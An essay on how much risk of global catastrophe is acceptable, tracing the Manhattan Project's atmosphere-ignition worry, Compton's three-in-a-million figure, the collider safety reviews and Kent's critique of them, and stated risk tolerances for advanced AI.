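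The worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere began at Berkeley in 1942, as the physicist Hans Bethe recalled in an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. His colleague Edward Teller pointed out that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The heat from that fusion might then fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

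Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a report of August 1946, 13 months after the test. Hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse and loses it when electrons radiate it away, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent. If the loss is greater than the gain at every temperature, the reaction dies out. The three physicists assumed fusion was as easy as they thought it could possibly be, and the loss was still always greater. Heating enough air to the most dangerous temperature, over 100 billion degrees, would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, whereas the bomb tested in 1945 contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

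At that temperature, however, the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain. In a comment printed in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), the historian Alex Wellerstein says they found this ratio a bit low given how uncertain the physics was. They ended by calling for more work. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe, who had grown tired of the subject, later played down how much concern remained in 1945.

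Later calculations removed the doubt. At Teller's request, a group under Gregory Breit redid the work in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and reached essentially the same conclusion. After a magazine article revived the fear in 1975, the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the calculation with modern computers. The laboratory's director, Batzel (1975), reported in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* that a 375-megaton explosion, several times larger than any bomb ever tested, would set off reactions adding less than 2.5% to its energy before they stopped, even with fusion rates far above the plausible range. An ocean with more than 100 times its real share of heavy hydrogen would not burn either. Batzel called ignition "completely impossible".

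### Where three in a million comes from

None of these calculations contains a probability. The figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, based on an interview with Compton. According to Buck, he had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and appears to be a mistake.

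Bethe rejected the story in 1976, writing that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Bethe as saying that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The article also casts doubt on how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

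The physicist Adrian Kent infers instead that Compton probably did give the number. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) notes that Compton never corrected the article, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. But Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced the number. In 2000 he asked Bethe, who replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

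So three in a million is useless as an estimate of the risk. It may still be a record, made 14 years later, of the risk Compton thought he could accept. Someone with that limit believes that losing everything would be about 333,000 times as bad as the bomb's benefits would be good. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, that would rule out any risk, so his own account is inconsistent about how much risk he would accept.

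### Seven thousand expected deaths

For one person, a three-in-a-million risk is minor. But in 1945 about 2.35 billion people would have shared it, which comes to

0.000003 × 2,350,000,000 = 7,050 expected deaths.

A three-in-a-million risk that the bomb test would kill everyone then alive equals, in expected deaths, about six hours of the Second World War, assuming 60 million deaths over six years. Someone who counted only those people, and who thought the bomb would shorten the war by a day or two, could reasonably have accepted the risk. Phil Goetz defended the decision in roughly this way. But if extinction would also prevent 20 trillion future lives, the expected loss grows by 60 million lives, and the bomb would have had to save about as many people as the whole war killed to justify the test.

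The benefit had also changed by the time of the test on 16 July 1945. Compton and Oppenheimer had pressed on because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany had surrendered two months earlier. A risk limit chosen for a race against Germany may be too high for a war against Japan alone.

Nearly all the people who weighed the danger were physicists. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who studied the episode, found no evidence that they told the civilian leaders of the United States about it. Hitler did hear about a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might go on forever, and got no clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" with the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. According to Nautilus, Germany neglected the bomb because its scientists doubted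 they could build one in time, not because of this danger.

Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1946, made a rare protest that year as the United States prepared to explode a bomb under water. He wrote to Bethe that he was no expert on nuclei but that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe would look very weak to an outsider. He worried less about the oceans than about science, because he thought the public might suppress scientific freedom altogether if it learned that physicists had been careless.

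### The collider reviews

A fear like Bridgman's arose half a century later. In 1999 newspapers reported that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to open near New York, might destroy the Earth. The most serious suggestion was that the collider might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable enough and had a negative charge, it would attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that this could not happen.

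Two groups looked for evidence that didn't depend entirely on theory. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and some of these collisions resemble those in the collider. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would be gone. Wit Busza and colleagues, who wrote Brookhaven's review, used the Moon's survival to set an upper limit on the risk. Arnon Dar and colleagues, working with the European laboratory CERN, relied on the observation that stars explode less often than they would if strangelets were destroying them.

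The results are bounds, meaning the highest risks that fit the evidence. The true risk could be zero, and according to accepted theory it is. Kent argues that anyone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were really that high. The table multiplies each bound for ten years of operation by a population of six billion.

| Review | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at that bound |
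|---|---|---|
| Dar, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza, first version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Busza, revised version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Busza, revised version, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

Busza's first version described a bound of one in 10,000, more than 30 times Compton's supposed limit, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at the mistake. On the most cautious assumptions, the Moon has had about 10,000 times as many chances to produce a dangerous strangelet as the collider would have. If the collider were almost certain to make one, we would expect about 10,000 on the Moon, and its survival would be extraordinarily unlikely. If the collider's chance were only one in 10,000, we would expect one strangelet on the Moon, and the probability that the Moon had produced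 none would be e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but gives no clear evidence against a one-in-10,000 chance.

Dar and colleagues made a similar error when they wrote that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the risk were one in 500 million a year, the chance of destroying the Earth over that time would be 63%.

After criticism from Kent, Busza's group removed the reassuring phrases and stated that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understands it, the American government had authorised the collider based partly on the first version. He knows of no attempt to seek approval again. The group insisted that the theoretical arguments were convincing even without a bound on the risk. That may be right, but the laboratory had made a different argument to the public.

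CERN published another review in 2008, before it opened the more powerful Large Hadron Collider, and again found no reason for concern. The reviewers calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the collider's whole programme about a billion times on the Sun. The comparison is imperfect because a particle made by a cosmic ray moves fast and might pass straight through the Sun, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay on Earth. The reviewers therefore also considered very dense stars. These stars would stop even the fast particles, yet they still exist.

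### Kent's missing limit

Kent's main complaint is that nobody had agreed on an acceptable risk before the physicists calculated their bounds and declared them low enough.

He argues that no government would allow the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. A one-in-50-million chance of killing six billion has the same expected number of deaths and, if we dislike risk, is at least as bad. So Dar's bound was not reassuring by itself. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told a journalist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, but any planner who adds up utilities as Harsanyi recommends has to do so. Someone could reject this calculation by arguing, as Fleurbaey does, that a shared risk is better than certain deaths because everyone faces it equally, but de Rújula's answer doesn't include such an argument.

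Kent then derives a limit from British rules on nuclear waste. These required operators to keep lowering the risk until the people living nearest, often only about five of them, had less than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of serious harm. That is about five millionths of an expected death per year. For an event that would kill six billion people, the same expected number of deaths corresponds to a yearly risk of roughly one in 10^15. Kent also tries counting future lives. If ten billion people live on Earth at any time, for 100 years each, for the next billion years, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives. The limit then falls to one in 10^22.

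This is ingenious, but the rule can be read another way. It limits each neighbour's risk to one in a million a year. If we apply it to each person separately, a collider with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of destroying the world would comply, because nobody's risk would exceed the limit for people living near the waste. If we apply it to expected deaths, the limit is a billion times stricter. The regulators never had to choose between these readings, because a leak from one site cannot kill everyone.

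Kent admits that he leaves out the benefits of a collider, which might lead to a discovery that saves many lives. Even a tiny chance of that could outweigh a risk of one in 10^15. He is also unconvinced by the "asteroid test", popular with some physicists, under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is below the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not be excused on the grounds that far more die of old age.

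### When the calculation may be wrong

All these limits assume that we can trust the calculated risk. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most when the answer is very small. The chance of catastrophe has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

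Suppose scientists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, which is 100 times the calculated risk. Refining the calculation to get a lower figure, say one in a trillion, would hardly change the total. A second argument that relies on different assumptions would help much more.

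The history of these risks contains many errors. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo produced about 15 megatons instead of the predicted six, because its designers had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Busza's group misjudged its own margin. Kent overstated one of that group's bounds by a factor of two in his published paper, and corrected the figure only in 2015, when a reader questioned it.

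This also gives a possible defence of Compton. If he thought there was a one-in-100 chance that the calculation was wrong, and a three-in-10,000 chance of ignition in that case, he would get three in a million. There is no record that he reasoned this way. Bethe's reply that ignition is impossible doesn't answer this defence, because the doubt is about whether the proof is sound. Later work answers that doubt. By 1975 physicists had measured the nitrogen reaction that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had to guess at, and several groups had repeated the argument. Batzel also pointed out that stars contain nitrogen at high temperatures and have never shown the unusually fast burning that ignition would need.

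Kent warns that the arguments for collider safety may be less independent than they look. The bounds on collider risk rely on assumptions about how strangelets form and move, so they could be wrong if the theory behind those assumptions is badly wrong.

### Limits for AI

Researchers have no theory of AI from which they could calculate its risks in this way, and have instead offered two kinds of number, forecasts and tolerances. A forecast is someone's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, while a tolerance is a risk threshold, the highest chance of catastrophe at which they would still go ahead.

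In the 2023 blog post *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. That is more than 6,000 times Compton's limit, and for eight billion people it comes to 160 million expected deaths. In the running example, where the best possible prize adds 40 to a person's life, a limit of 2% would fit someone with a legacy worth 1,900, so Aaronson's number is compatible with caring greatly about what comes after us. But his prize is knowledge, and less curious people would presumably accept a much lower risk.

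In 2024 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops advanced AI, put the chance that AI will end humanity at about 10% or 20% and added that the probable good outcome outweighs the bad one. The percentages are a forecast, while the second remark suggests that he would tolerate at least that much risk, unless he meant that others would build the technology anyway and refusing would not remove the risk. A developer who continues despite forecasting a 10% chance of disaster is therefore not necessarily saying that 10% is acceptable.

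In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues blurred the distinction in another way. They proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of a very powerful AI. This is a forecast, whereas Compton's three in a million was a limit, so a company could calculate it carefully and still not know what probability should make it stop.

In 2025 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked AI companies to prove that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million, in line with what regulators expect of nuclear reactors. If losing control would kill everyone, this limit allows 80 expected deaths a year. It is two million times stricter than Aaronson's 2%, though the 2% covers the whole gamble rather than a single year. It is ten million times looser than Kent's limit, because Russell borrows the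 probability from nuclear safety, whereas Kent borrows the expected number of deaths.

In its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, the European Union asks developers to define in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, and to explain why. European regulators have not chosen a number themselves. This approach meets Kent's demand that the limit be set before the risk is assessed. It doesn't meet his other demand, that people with no stake in the experiment take part in the debate, because each company writes its own criteria. The EU also doesn't ask companies to get the agreement of anyone else who would bear the risk.

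### Surviving the gamble

Before the 1945 test, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* notes that physicists already knew this was impossible. Our survival alone does not prove them right, because no one would have survived ignition to see that they were wrong.

Even if we ignore that problem, one survival is weak evidence that the risk was small. Suppose that before the test we thought the risk was equally likely to be 10% or three in a million. The world had a 90% chance of surviving in the first case and was almost certain to survive in the second, so its survival lowers the probability that the risk was 10% only from 50% to 47%. Many survivals would normally be stronger evidence. If a collider had a 10% chance of destroying the Earth each year, the Earth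 would have only a 12% chance of surviving 20 years.

But people can only observe that they survived. Even if most planets like ours had been destroyed, observers on the remaining ones would find a perfect safety record. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids this bias. If natural disasters of the kind that colliders might cause were common, most planets with observers would have formed early, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters strike a given planet less than about once in a billion years. This evidence does not depend on whether anyone has ever switched on a collider.
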